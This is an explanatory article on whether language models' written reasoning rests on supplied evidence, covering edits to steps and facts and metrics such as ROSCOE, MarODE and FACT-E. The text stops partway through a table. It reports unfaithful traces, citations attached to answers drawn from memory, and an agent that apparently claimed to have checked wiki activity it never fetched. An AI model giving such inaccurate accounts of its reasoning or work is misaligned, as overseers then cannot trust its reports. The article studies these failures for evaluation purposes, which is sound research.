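# Testing whether a language model's written reasoning rests on its evidence: edits to steps, edits to facts, and what each can show

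## What it means for written reasoning to rest on evidence

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a fragment of text) at a time. Many such models write out some working before they answer a question, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) defines it as the sequence of intermediate tokens that a model produces before its final answer.

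A model is often given material along with the question. A user may paste in a contract, or a search system may find relevant passages and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These documents, premises or data are the evidence. The evidence, the question, the instructions and any output from tools make up the generation context, which is everything the model could read while it wrote the trace. In these settings, the answer should come from the documents, and the trace should show how. Researchers test how far this holds by changing, for example, a sentence of the trace or a fact in a document, and observing what the model does next.

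People read traces to decide whether to believe the answer. Having models write out their reasoning began as a way to raise accuracy, as Lim and colleagues point out, and only later became a way to explain answers to users. Researchers also use traces as explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that about a quarter explicitly treat the trace as a way of interpreting the model.

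It is less clear how much reading the trace helps. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems each, with AI answers of which half were wrong. Participants who saw only the solution accepted 60.9% of the correct answers, and those who also saw the model's raw trace accepted 76.0%. But by the paper's figures, both groups accepted a little over half of the wrong answers, so the trace did not visibly help people catch mistakes. These are rough estimates, since each condition had 25 people. Users of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic products generally see a summary of the trace instead of the raw trace. Layout also matters. The 50 participants in the study by Lim and colleagues preferred traces in the form of plans or subproblems, but found errors more reliably in plain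 step-by-step ones.

### One pump, four properties

Suppose the evidence consists of two documents. Document 1 reads "The Halden plant made this pump." Document 2 reads "The Halden plant is in Norway." A user asks which country the pump comes from. The model writes that the Halden plant made the pump, that the Halden plant is in Norway, and that the pump therefore comes from Norway. It answers "Norway".

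This output has no obvious faults, but four different things could be right about it, and each can be true when the next is not.

An answer can be correct even when the steps leading to it are unsupported, because correctness depends only on the answer and the world. If the model had written that a plant in Bergen made the pump, and that Bergen is in Norway, the answer would still be correct, although document 1 contradicts the first step. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check every step of 437 traces against the source documents. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The share in ordinary use could be quite different, because the test set deliberately consists of difficult traces on which automated judges had disagreed.

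Steps can have support, a relation between texts in which the evidence entails or backs what a step states, whether or not the model used that evidence. Anyone who has both the documents and the trace can check for support. Software often checks with a natural language inference classifier, a model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) uses such a classifier in one of the three components of MarODE, its quality score for traces. Each step's score starts at 0.5, rises in proportion to the probability of entailment and falls in proportion to the probability of contradiction, and the component is the average over steps. Nandi and colleagues call this grounding in evidence, but it measures support, because the classifier compares two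 texts without involving the model that wrote the trace.

A step is grounded if the evidence causes it to read as it does, so that it would change if the evidence changed. Halden is a real town in Norway, and a model may well have learned that in training. It could then write "the Halden plant is in Norway" without being influenced by document 2. That step would be fully supported but not grounded, and it would look exactly like a step that is both.

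Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call it post-rationalization when, for example, a model already has "Berlin" stored as the capital of Germany and then cites whichever document agrees. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal impact on it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory even when given documents. They replaced a value, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it can't have taken it from the passages. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, and the four larger models attached citations to these claims about as often as to the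 rest. The rate depends on the edit, and for one model it rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers identified claims made from memory no better than chance. They attribute this to the model selecting citations that agree with its memory. This explanation works well for unedited documents, where memory and text agree and a support check has no mismatch to detect. It fits their own measurement less well, because the passages by then contained the false value and a better classifier should have detected the contradiction.

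Finally, the trace can be faithful, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines as reflecting the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. Suppose the prompt also contains a customer's offhand remark that the pump is Norwegian, and the model takes its answer from that remark. Both steps in the trace may come straight from the documents and may change whenever the documents do, but the trace still isn't faithful because the answer came from the remark.

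Researchers disagree about how much a trace can leave out and still be faithful. Barez and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that traces frequently diverge from the computation behind the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that one popular test fails to distinguish incomplete traces from unfaithful ones. In this test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and count the trace as unfaithful if the hint affected the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. In some models, more than half of the traces that fail this test pass other tests of faithfulness. A hint can also affect the answer by changing what the model writes in the trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint. For example, the customer's remark might have made the model more likely to write down the Norwegian location, and the answer might then have followed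 from the written steps. It seems best to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, based on how well the trace represents what produced the answer.

A trace can also have some of these properties without the others. A model that misreads document 2, writes "Sweden" and answers "Sweden" has a wrong answer and an unsupported step, but its trace is faithful. The step may also be grounded, since document 2 caused it. Pham and colleagues, who call support "context faithfulness", likewise note that a step can reflect the model's actual process while contradicting the source.

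### Three causal links

The evidence can influence the answer by two routes, which makes three links in all.

```
evidence ────────> trace ────────> answer
    │                                 ▲
    └────────── direct path ──────────┘
```

The direct path exists because the documents usually remain in the context while the model writes its answer. The model can then read "Norway" off document 2, whatever the trace contains. Grounding concerns the link from evidence to trace, while faithfulness depends largely on the link from trace to answer. The diagram leaves out the model's memory, which can influence both the trace and the answer.

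A step edit changes one or more sentences of a finished trace and leaves the evidence unchanged. In the pump example, an experimenter replaces "Norway" with "Sweden" in the step about the plant, lets the model answer from there, and checks whether the answer becomes "Sweden". This tests the link from trace to answer, but it can't test the link from evidence to trace, because the model had finished the trace before the edit. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the documents had no effect, since the model may have taken "Norway" from document 2 by the direct path.

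In an evidence edit, the experimenter changes or removes part of the evidence, and the model then writes a new trace and a new answer. For example, if the experimenter puts "Sweden" into document 2 and "Sweden" then appears in the trace, document 2 shaped that step, which is what grounding means. The new answer is harder to interpret, because the edit could have affected it through the trace, directly from the evidence, or both.

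Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, use a notation that keeps the links apart. For a question *q*, the model draws a trace *r* from p(*r* | *q*, C₁) and then an answer *a* from p(*a* | *q*, C₂, *r*). Here C₁ is the evidence available during the reasoning and C₂ the evidence available at the moment of answering. In ordinary use they are identical, but an experimenter can set them separately:

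- vary C₁ and compare the traces, which tests evidence → trace;
- hold C₂ fixed and alter *r*, which tests trace → answer;
- hold *r* fixed and alter C₂, which tests the direct path.

A crossed test gives the model a trace written from one version of the evidence together with a different version of that evidence. The trace still has "Norway" but document 2 now has "Sweden", and the answer shows which one the model followed. Li and colleagues therefore treat a stored trace as a third possible source of the answer, alongside the documents and the model's memory.

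### Why reading the trace can't settle it

When a step and an answer agree, the step may have produced the answer, or something else may have produced both. An experimenter can tell these apart by editing the step. If the answer changes to match the edit, a common cause can't explain the agreement, because the experimenter chose what the step contains.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny models on chains of arithmetic modulo 97, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A model can get the last number from the middle step, or it can ignore that step and work out the whole expression from the prompt. Both procedures generate the same text when the chain has no errors, so reading the text can't show which one the model used. But if the middle step is changed to 30 − 19, a model that uses the step answers 11, while a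 model that ignores it still answers 96. In the experiments, models relied on the step when the training data contained few corrupted steps, and increasingly bypassed it once the corruption passed a threshold.

An intervention still needs a baseline. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's own statement into a different passage and reran the model to see whether it would now cite that passage. In one variant, the answer already cited the passage for another sentence. On one dataset, 58 of 69 reruns cited it with the planted words, but 69 of 69 cited it without them, so the planted words don't explain the high rate. For passages the answer had not cited, the baseline was zero, and the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on Wikipedia-based questions. This is decent evidence that citations can follow surface wording, but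 weaker evidence about where the answer came from, since a model could use the right article and then attach the wrong citation number.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides the faithfulness of a trace into three requirements, which it estimates with entropies, attention masks and gradients. P stands for the prompt, including any documents, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

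- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low. This is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has the trace.
- Completeness: given the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. This conditional mutual information is the further drop in uncertainty from having the prompt as well.
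- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that perturbing the trace changes the answer. Unlike the other two, this requires an intervention.

Only completeness concerns the evidence, and only indirectly, because P also contains the question, the instructions and any stray remark. A model would fail completeness if it followed the customer's guess whatever its trace concluded, or if it used facts from document 2 that never appear in the trace.

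Jia and colleagues describe the three requirements as logically independent, but sufficiency and completeness are not quite independent, at least when both refer to the same probability distribution. By definition, I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C), so it can never exceed H(A | C), and a trace that fully determines the answer is automatically complete. This matters for the arithmetic models. If a model skips the middle step in its computation but still writes it correctly, the written step determines the final number, so sufficiency and completeness are both perfect. Only necessity fails, because the answer came entirely by the direct path.

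None of the three requirements establishes grounding, because none tests whether the evidence shaped the trace. The model that learned the plant's location in training meets all three. Its trace determines the answer, the documents add nothing once the trace is known, and changing "Norway" to "Sweden" in the step changes the answer. Yet the model could have written the same trace if document 2 had been blank.

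## Damaging traces to test the metrics that score them

Thousands of traces are too many to read by hand, so researchers have written programs that give each trace a quality score. An easy way to test such a program is to damage a trace on purpose and see whether its score falls. The damage consists of step edits, like the change from "Norway" to "Sweden" in the pump example, but researchers then rerun only the scoring program, not the model. The result therefore depends on the score and the kind of damage, and it is relevant to grounding only if the damage disturbs the connection between the trace and its evidence.

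### ROSCOE and ReCEval

In *ROSCOE*, an early and influential example, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues at Meta AI (2022) sorted the errors they found in traces into nine types, such as repetition, bad arithmetic and details that don't match the problem. In one mismatch, Anakin catches 10 fish in the problem, but Locsin catches them in the step. The researchers then wrote 12 rules that insert errors automatically, applied them to worked solutions from existing datasets, and labelled each solution as damaged or intact.

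ROSCOE itself is a set of 18 scores. Several of them compare the trace with the source text, meaning the problem statement and any context that came with it. The program turns each step and each source sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. One score is then

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σᵢ ½ [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)]

where hᵢ is one of the N steps, sⱼ is a source sentence and cos is the similarity of their embeddings. Despite its name, this score measures resemblance between texts, which is a weaker relation than support. "The Halden plant is in Sweden" closely resembles document 2 while contradicting it. ROSCOE has a separate score for contradictions, which uses a natural language inference classifier.

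*ReCEval* (2023) introduced a score with two parts, correctness and informativeness. Correctness depends on whether each step follows from the input and the earlier steps, again according to an inference classifier. Informativeness depends on whether a step adds something new that helps to reach the answer.

To measure how well a score tracks damage, Golovneva and colleagues used Somers' D, a rank correlation. Let X be the quality label and Y the score under test. Take every pair of traces whose labels differ. A pair is concordant if the less damaged trace has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Then

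D(Y | X) = τ(X, Y) / τ(X, X) = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (pairs with different labels)

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. D is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a useless one and −1 for a ranking that is exactly backwards. If the score has no ties, a D of 0.28 means that it puts 64% of the pairs in the right order, against 50% for coin flips. The division by τ(X, X) matters because many traces share a label. If half the traces are damaged and half intact, about half of all pairs have equal labels, and the simplest form of Kendall's τ can't exceed 0.5 even for a perfect score.

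By this measure, ROSCOE's best group of scores reached between 0.79 and 1.00 on each of six datasets, while no older metric got above about 0.51. These are best cases, because Golovneva and colleagues reported the highest value across types of damage. The 1.00, for example, came from repetition scores that caught every duplicated step. Against human judgments of errors in real model output, the highest values ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, and the paper calls most of these correlations moderate.

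There were signs that the scores had been fitted to the damage. Golovneva and colleagues had trained their embedding model on damaged solutions as negative examples. When they used an off-the-shelf model instead, the correlation for one group of scores on ASDIV, a set of short arithmetic problems, fell from 0.879 to 0.198. They suspected that training on the damage patterns explained the gain on ASDIV, though the choice of embedding model made little difference on most other datasets. Cutoffs also didn't carry over between datasets. A threshold that detects repetition in one dataset would flag almost every trace in another, including intact ones.

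### Fourteen ways to damage a trace

Nandi and colleagues designed their March 2026 score, MarODE, partly in response to this problem. They took 8,600 claims from LIAR and PolitiFact, two collections of fact-checked political statements. Five models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, wrote a trace for every claim under each of three prompts with different numbers of worked examples. Each model produced 25,800 traces.

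The prompt contained the claim, some evidence sentences and the correct verdict, and the model had to write steps connecting the evidence to that verdict. This is fine for producing text to score, but the traces can't show how any model reached a verdict. Their grounding is also doubtful, because a model given the verdict can write plausible steps toward it without relying much on the evidence.

Nandi and colleagues then damaged the traces with fourteen operations. The last column gives the failure that they say each operation targets.

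| Operation | What it does to the trace | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate ambiguity | Makes the second-to-last step vague | Justification of the verdict |
| Temporal confusion | Changes or misorders times | Temporal coherence |
| Unsupported conclusion | Adds a conclusion that earlier steps don't support | Evidence grounding |
| Irrelevant elaboration | Adds fluent side material | Logical focus |
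| Duplication | Repeats steps word for word | Redundancy |
| Underspecification | Removes important details | Completeness of steps |
| Antonym insertion | Puts opposites into key claims | Semantic consistency |
| Definitional redundancy | Repeats definitions | Conciseness |
| Modal logic confusion | Mixes up possible, necessary and certain | Logical modality |
| Ordering | Rearranges the steps | Causal structure |
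| Quantifier abuse | Distorts claims about "all" or "some" | Quantitative validity |
| Random hyphenation | Inserts stray hyphens | Surface noise |
| Key concept swap | Replaces central entities or concepts | Conceptual integrity |
| Final verdict insertion | States the verdict too early | Closure |

Each trace gets a target number of edits p between 0 and 6. The program draws operations at random without repeats, and if one can't be applied it tries another. The damaged trace then has the target score

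s(p) = 1 − 0.1p

so an intact trace has 1.0 and a trace with six edits has 0.4. Somers' D uses only the order of these targets, so the 0.1 is immaterial. What does matter is the assumption that more edits always mean a worse trace. A trace with stray hyphens and one repeated step has a target of 0.8, below the 0.9 of a trace in which a single edit has replaced the central entity. Most readers would probably rank those two the other way round. With random draws such cases partly cancel out, but they limit how high a sensible score can get.

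### How MarODE computes its score

MarODE is the average of three components, with equal weights by default. Two of them use only the trace.

The coherence component measures whether neighbouring steps resemble each other. The program turns each step into an embedding and sets up a random walk over the steps, in which a jump from step i to step j is more likely the more similar they are:

Pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)/τ)

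Here eᵢ is the embedding of step i, and τ is now a temperature that controls how strongly the walk favours similar steps. The program simulates 256 walks, and the component is the share of jumps that land on an adjacent step. Backward and forward jumps count equally, so a fully reversed trace would score about the same as the original.

The quality component is half redundancy and half direction. For redundancy, the program counts the words that appear in only one of two steps, calls that number d, and assigns a penalty of exp(−d/4). Identical steps get the full penalty of 1, and steps that differ in four words get about 0.37. The redundancy score is 1 minus the average penalty over all pairs of steps. For direction, an inference classifier compares each step with the one before it. Its probabilities of entailment (eᵢ) and contradiction (cᵢ) give a signal Sᵢ = ½(eᵢ − cᵢ + 1), which drives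 a "belief" p that starts at 0.5:

dp/dt = r (Sᵢ − 0.5) p(1 − p)

with r a constant rate. This is the ordinary differential equation behind the "ODE" in the name. It looks more elaborate than it is. Because Sᵢ stays fixed during a step, the equation just adds an amount proportional to Sᵢ − 0.5 to the log-odds of p, and the final belief depends on the sum of those amounts. Nandi and colleagues prefer this to multiplying probabilities because one extreme step can't swamp the rest.

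Only the evidence component involves the documents. For each step, the program finds the most similar evidence sentence and, if the two are similar enough, runs the inference classifier on the pair:

Eᵢ = clip₍₀,₁₎ (0.5 + λₑ · Prᵢ(entail) − λ_c · Prᵢ(contradict))

E = (1/(K + 1)) Σᵢ Eᵢ

The λs are weights, "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over steps 0 to K.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the classifier assigns a 95% probability that document 2 entails "the Halden plant is in Norway" and a 1% probability that it contradicts that claim. The step then scores 0.97. If an edit changes "Norway" to "Sweden" and the two probabilities swap, the step scores 0.03. In a three-step trace, this lowers the evidence component by about 0.31 and the whole MarODE score by about 0.10.

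This design can underrate steps that combine documents. The conclusion that the pump comes from Norway follows from documents 1 and 2 together, but the program compares it with only one sentence, and neither sentence entails it alone. A good classifier should therefore return "neutral", which gives the step a score near 0.5, lower than a step that merely copies a document. Much of reasoning from evidence consists of combining documents, so this could be a serious source of noise.

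### What the evidence component adds

The evidence component alone has a Somers' D of about 0.20 to 0.24 against the damage targets, which is moderate for this experiment. Nandi and colleagues conclude that it adds little when combined with the other components and that coherence contributes the most, but the results in their tables are more mixed. The LIAR and PolitiFact rows below are averages over the three prompts, and the last three rows use human ratings instead of damage.

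| Traces | Full MarODE | Without evidence | Evidence alone | Coherence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B-CoT | 0.294 | 0.327 | 0.235 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 0.237 | 0.209 | 0.196 | 0.175 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 0.288 | 0.328 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA-8B | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.237 | 0.283 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.263 | 0.231 | 0.214 | 0.201 |
| LIAR | 0.262 | 0.276 | 0.209 | 0.239 |
| PolitiFact | 0.284 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.225 |
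| EntailmentBank (human) | 0.170 | 0.023 | 0.169 | 0.031 |
| ProofWriter (human) | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.137 | 0.214 |
| StrategyQA (human) | 0.226 | 0.273 | 0.074 | 0.125 |

Dropping the evidence component improves the score for three of the five models and on LIAR. It worsens the score for the other two models, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, and on PolitiFact. For those two models, evidence alone does better than coherence alone, and adding evidence to coherence raises D by almost 0.06. With 25,800 traces per model, these differences are too large to be sampling noise. It's unclear why the models differ. Coherence plus quality does better than coherence plus evidence on LIAR but not on PolitiFact, although the paper's text describes it as consistently better.

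The human ratings come from a separate test on traces that were not deliberately damaged. Three experts rated 150 traces from each of four reasoning benchmarks on logic, clarity, use of the evidence and overall quality. On EntailmentBank, a set of science explanations that build on supplied facts, removing evidence from MarODE lowers its agreement with the raters from 0.170 to 0.023. Removing it does not change agreement on ProofWriter, a set of formal logic puzzles, and raises agreement on StrategyQA, where questions often call for general knowledge. The fourth benchmark, the arithmetic set GSM8K, has no separate evidence result. With 150 traces per benchmark, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.06, so the StrategyQA difference could well be chance, while the EntailmentBank difference is less likely to be.

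So "evidence adds little" is roughly right as an average over these tests, but the average hides large effects in both directions.

### Does evidence matter less, or did the damage miss it?

Nandi and colleagues offer two explanations. Coherence may really be more fundamental to the quality of reasoning, with evidence as a secondary signal that helps when it directly supports a step and adds noise when its relevance is ambiguous. Or the test may have used the wrong kind of damage. They note that evaluators often score traces without the full evidence the model had, and that edits confined to the steps may not capture grounding. A proper test would then need to damage factual consistency and the attribution of claims to evidence.

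The list of operations favours the explanation that the damage missed the evidence. The paper labels one of the fourteen operations as targeting evidence grounding, but defines it as a conclusion that *prior steps* don't support, which is a fault inside the trace. By these definitions, none of the fourteen targets the relation between the trace and the evidence, and all of them leave the evidence unchanged.

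A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that all fourteen operations succeed equally often and that traces are spread evenly from zero to six edits. Any given operation then appears in 6/14, or 43%, of the traces with six edits, and in 21% of traces overall. Now imagine a program that detects unsupported conclusions perfectly and reacts to nothing else. Compare a trace that has i edits with one that has more, say j. The chance that only the more damaged trace contains the operation, minus the chance that only the less damaged one does, is

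(j/14)(1 − i/14) − (i/14)(1 − j/14) = (j − i)/14

Among pairs with different numbers of edits, the average gap j − i is 8/3, so the program would have a Somers' D of (8/3)/14, or about 0.19. That is lower than full MarODE's score for all five models. The program would therefore look like a weak metric from the correlations alone, even though it flawlessly detects the only operation labelled as evidence grounding.

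The actual evidence component does slightly better than 0.19, so it must also respond to other operations. Antonyms, swapped concepts, wrong dates and distorted quantifiers can all make a step contradict a document that used to support it. Other operations, such as reordering or repeating steps, don't make the steps less supported. The component averages the scores of individual steps, so reordering them leaves it unchanged, and repeating a well-supported step can even raise it. These responses are correct, but they count against the component because the target score falls with every edit.

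All of this concerns support, since step edits can't test grounding in the causal sense.

Flaws in the damage can't be the whole explanation, because evidence added nothing on ProofWriter even in the human ratings, which involved no damage. On EntailmentBank, coherence and quality together were almost useless, which counts against the view that coherence matters more. A flawed evidence component may explain some of the pattern, for instance if comparing each step with a single sentence works for some datasets and fails for others. Nandi and colleagues didn't test this. A direct test would keep the trace unchanged, swap in evidence that no longer supports it, and check which component's score falls.

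Access to the documents doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Nandi and colleagues also had a language model grade each damaged trace, with the claim, the verdict and the evidence in its prompt. Its grades had a Somers' D of only 0.01 to 0.05. The grader had only 7 billion parameters, so a current model might do far better.

### Sensitivity to one kind of damage doesn't carry over

The older metrics did badly on traces with the new damage. ROSCOE's best group of scores had a Somers' D of about 0.11 to 0.14, its average over groups was below 0.10, and ReCEval stayed below 0.05. According to Nandi and colleagues, ROSCOE is tied to the mechanical patterns it was designed to detect, so a high correlation on one set of edits may be weak evidence about reasoning in general.

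This is probably right, but a fall from above 0.9 to around 0.1 overstates the case, because much else changed between the two experiments. Golovneva and colleagues reported the best result across types of damage, while Nandi and colleagues mixed fourteen types in the same traces. The task also changed, from separating damaged solutions from intact ones to ranking seven levels of damage. Nandi and colleagues gave every metric the same off-the-shelf embedding model, so ROSCOE was tested without its special training. MarODE's reported improvement of 235% to 279% is relative to the average of ROSCOE's four groups, one of which measures fluency and has a correlation near zero. MarODE's correlation is about twice that of the best group. This is a solid improvement, but it means ordering about 64% of pairs correctly instead of 56%.

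The same warning applies to MarODE, since Nandi and colleagues chose both the components and the damage. If they had used six operations that contradict the documents and one that reorders steps, the evidence component might well have ranked first. The ranking partly reflects the mix of edits, and it isn't obvious what the right mix would be. The errors that models make in practice would be a natural guide, but Nandi and colleagues made the fourteen operations equally likely.

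### FACT-E: damage as part of the score

ROSCOE and MarODE use damaged traces to test a finished score, while *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses them in computing the score. Sun, Zuo and colleagues worry that language models approve too readily of their own reasoning, so they have a model choose between the real trace and a damaged one instead of asking it whether a trace is good.

The program cuts a trace after step i, and a model writes an alternative continuation with a specified fault, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept, an invalid generalization, steps in the wrong order or a contradiction. A judge model then sees the original and alternative continuations after the same beginning and picks the more logical one. Since a model wrote both in a similar style, familiarity with the style shouldn't favour either. Sun and colleagues define intra-chain faithfulness as the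 share of comparisons, over all cuts and faults, in which the judge picks the original. They multiply this share by the judge's confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer.

In one FACT-E example, a trace correctly concludes that 1 raised to an enormous power is 1, but it also brings up the irrelevant rule that any number to the power 0 is 1. FACT-E gives this trace a score of 0.596. Using the score to select among several candidate traces from GPT-4o-mini raises accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 78.7% to 86.6%. This gain is hard to interpret because the published prompt for the score's second number has a slot for the correct answer. If the selection experiment filled that slot, some of the improvement came from supplying the correct answer during scoring.

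FACT-E measures how steps depend on earlier steps and whether a judge thinks the whole trace leads to the answer. It doesn't measure whether the trace rests on the evidence. The judge's prompts contain the question and the reasoning but no source documents, and the main benchmarks are mathematics and commonsense questions that have none. The earlier trace in which a plant in Bergen made the pump would probably beat every damaged continuation and score close to 1, although document 1 contradicts its first step. The first cut also comes after step 1, so FACT-E never damages the opening step, which is often where a trace that works from documents first uses the evidence.

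## Judging a trace without the material it was written from

Like FACT-E, many evaluations leave out the documents. They give a judge, usually another language model, the trace, the question and little else. The judge can check whether the steps fit together, but not whether the documents support them.

In the pump example, the original documents support every step. If document 2 had placed the plant in Sweden, the second step would contradict the evidence, and if document 2 were missing, nothing would support that step. The trace is the same in all three cases, so a judge given only the trace cannot distinguish them. If the judge can locate Halden without the documents, it will probably approve all three.

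*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines cross-source grounding as a relation among an answer, its citations and the pool of retrieved documents, so the same wording can pass with one pool and fail with another. The unit of evaluation is therefore the triple (*q*, *D*, *a*) of question, documents and answer. Grounding here means that the documents support the answer, not that they caused the model to produce it.

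They also check whether the sources are independent. If a dealer's website copies document 1, citing both pages adds no evidence. Zhao and colleagues audited 256 runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own check of the answer. In 85 runs (33.2%), the cited pages traced back to too few independent sources. In another 32, the assistant retrieved conflicting documents but didn't acknowledge the conflict. Requiring more than one independent source is strict, since one good document can fully support a claim, but nobody could check for independence from the answer alone.

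### What usually goes missing

Someone who judges a trace later may lack any part of the generation context:

- Retrieved passages, as in FACT-E.
- Tool outputs and the state of other systems. This matters most for agents, which are models that work over many steps by calling tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists workspace files, database records, execution results and live web content among the things a judge can't read from the text it receives. If a trace contains "all tests passed", only the test output can confirm it.
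- Instructions. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had judges decide whether recordings of computer tasks were successful. Without the task instruction, one judge approved 98.9% of the recordings, whether or not they belonged to the task in question.
- The reasoning itself. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI models on human rights cases. OpenAI never exposes the raw trace of these models and the summary it returns is often empty, so the researchers scored only the final assessment.
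- Material that a developer put into the prompt in advance. A log of tool calls doesn't contain it, as Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, points out.

### A better judge doesn't make up for missing evidence

The most direct comparison is to give judges the same claims with and without the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) did this with 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. A frontier judge without the source scored 0.119 lower than a mid-tier judge with it on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. A judge without the source misses unsupported claims and also rejects supported ones. Showing the source reduced the share of supported claims that a judge wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%.

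The benefit is less certain when the judge has to find the errors itself. In a second test, on 400 answers with 562 errors marked by people, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 40% more of the errors when it had the source. But this held only under a generous rule for deciding whether a complaint matched a marked error.

A judge's detection rate can be misleading unless it is compared with how often the judge flags clean runs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserted six types of fault into an agent's runs, four of which left the final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four types of fault, but it flagged the clean versions just as often. When told to check each step of the run, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It was still poor at checking the reply. When the fault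 was an invented promise in the reply, its flag rate was only 18 percentage points higher than for clean runs with the steps, and 16 points higher without them.

Flynt describes a case in which two strong judges approved an answer that an agent hadn't properly checked. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was asked whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie in a simulated company's Confluence wiki on 2 March 2026. It answered that no such page existed and that Sam had created the relevant page, and it cited a Zoom meeting and another wiki page. The judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, received only the question and the written answer, which they scored 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date," but the log of tool calls shows that the agent never fetched CONF-PROD-002, the page whose existence it denied.

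GroundEval, Flynt's scoring program, compares such a log with a list of the places an agent should have searched. It scored the answer 0.000 and the search 0.273. For questions of this type, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the search 0.7, so the overall score was 0.191.

This is a good illustration but weak evidence about judges in general. It concerns a single response. The answer was also wrong, so a judge with the correct answer could have caught the error without the log. Flynt didn't give the two judges the log, so it's unclear whether they would have used it. The paper suggests that such failures are common, but it has three worked examples, and only this one includes scores from judges.

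### How well judges do with the evidence

Giving a judge the facts may not help if its instructions don't explain how to use them. In *CARGO*, Chhabra, Patel and Medrano (2026) studied judges for a technical support assistant. Such a judge usually compares each answer with a reference answer, but the closest reference often concerns another customer's case. If that case is closed, a correct answer that the current customer's case is pending looks like an error. One judge that used this method rejected all 50 such correct answers, and it still rejected them all when its prompt included the facts of the actual case.

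Chhabra and colleagues then rewrote the instructions and scoring criteria so that the reference served only as a guide to procedure and the judge checked facts against the actual case. The judge now accepted all 50 correct answers and caught all 50 answers with a planted contradiction. Their performance index, the share of faulty answers a judge penalizes minus the share of acceptable answers it penalizes, rose from 0 to 0.58. Removing the facts while keeping the rest of the method reduced the index only to 0.52.

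That small drop probably understates how much the facts help the judge. Without them, the judge still caught 46 of the 50 planted contradictions (92%). Of the 50, 46 also altered a case number (31) or a service tag (15), and in the paper's examples the question contains that number or tag. If this is true of all 46, the judge could have caught them by comparing the answer with the question.

CARGO also has a sensible rule for incomplete records. A claim can be supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and only a contradiction counts against the answer, because a value missing from the record isn't necessarily false. But this rule lets invented details through. The judge accepted 43 of 46 answers with fabricated details that the record didn't cover. It also accepted 40 of 50 answers with a corrupted procedure, even though the reference contained the correct one. Those 40 included all 14 answers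 in which the researchers had swapped the policy.

Pham and colleagues' GRACE benchmark tests how well judges find unsupported steps when they have the complete source text. Ten models wrote traces for questions from four datasets. Two of these, MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA, require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA contain reasoning problems from exams. Two people independently labelled each of the 2,044 steps in the test traces. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a separate annotator settled disagreements.

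Pham and colleagues sort the errors into two groups. Grounding errors include claims that no passage supports, contradictions, facts attached to the wrong entity, and statements that evidence is missing when it is there. Inference errors include reversed implications, misread arguments, broken rules and conclusions stronger than the premises allow. People marked 44% to 49% of the steps in the Wikipedia datasets as unsupported, and 29% to 31% of those in the exam datasets.

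Each judge received the source text, the question, the trace and the list of error types. The table shows averages over the four datasets. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that the judge flags, and a perfect score is 100.

| Judge | F1 for finding unsupported steps | F1 for naming the type of error |
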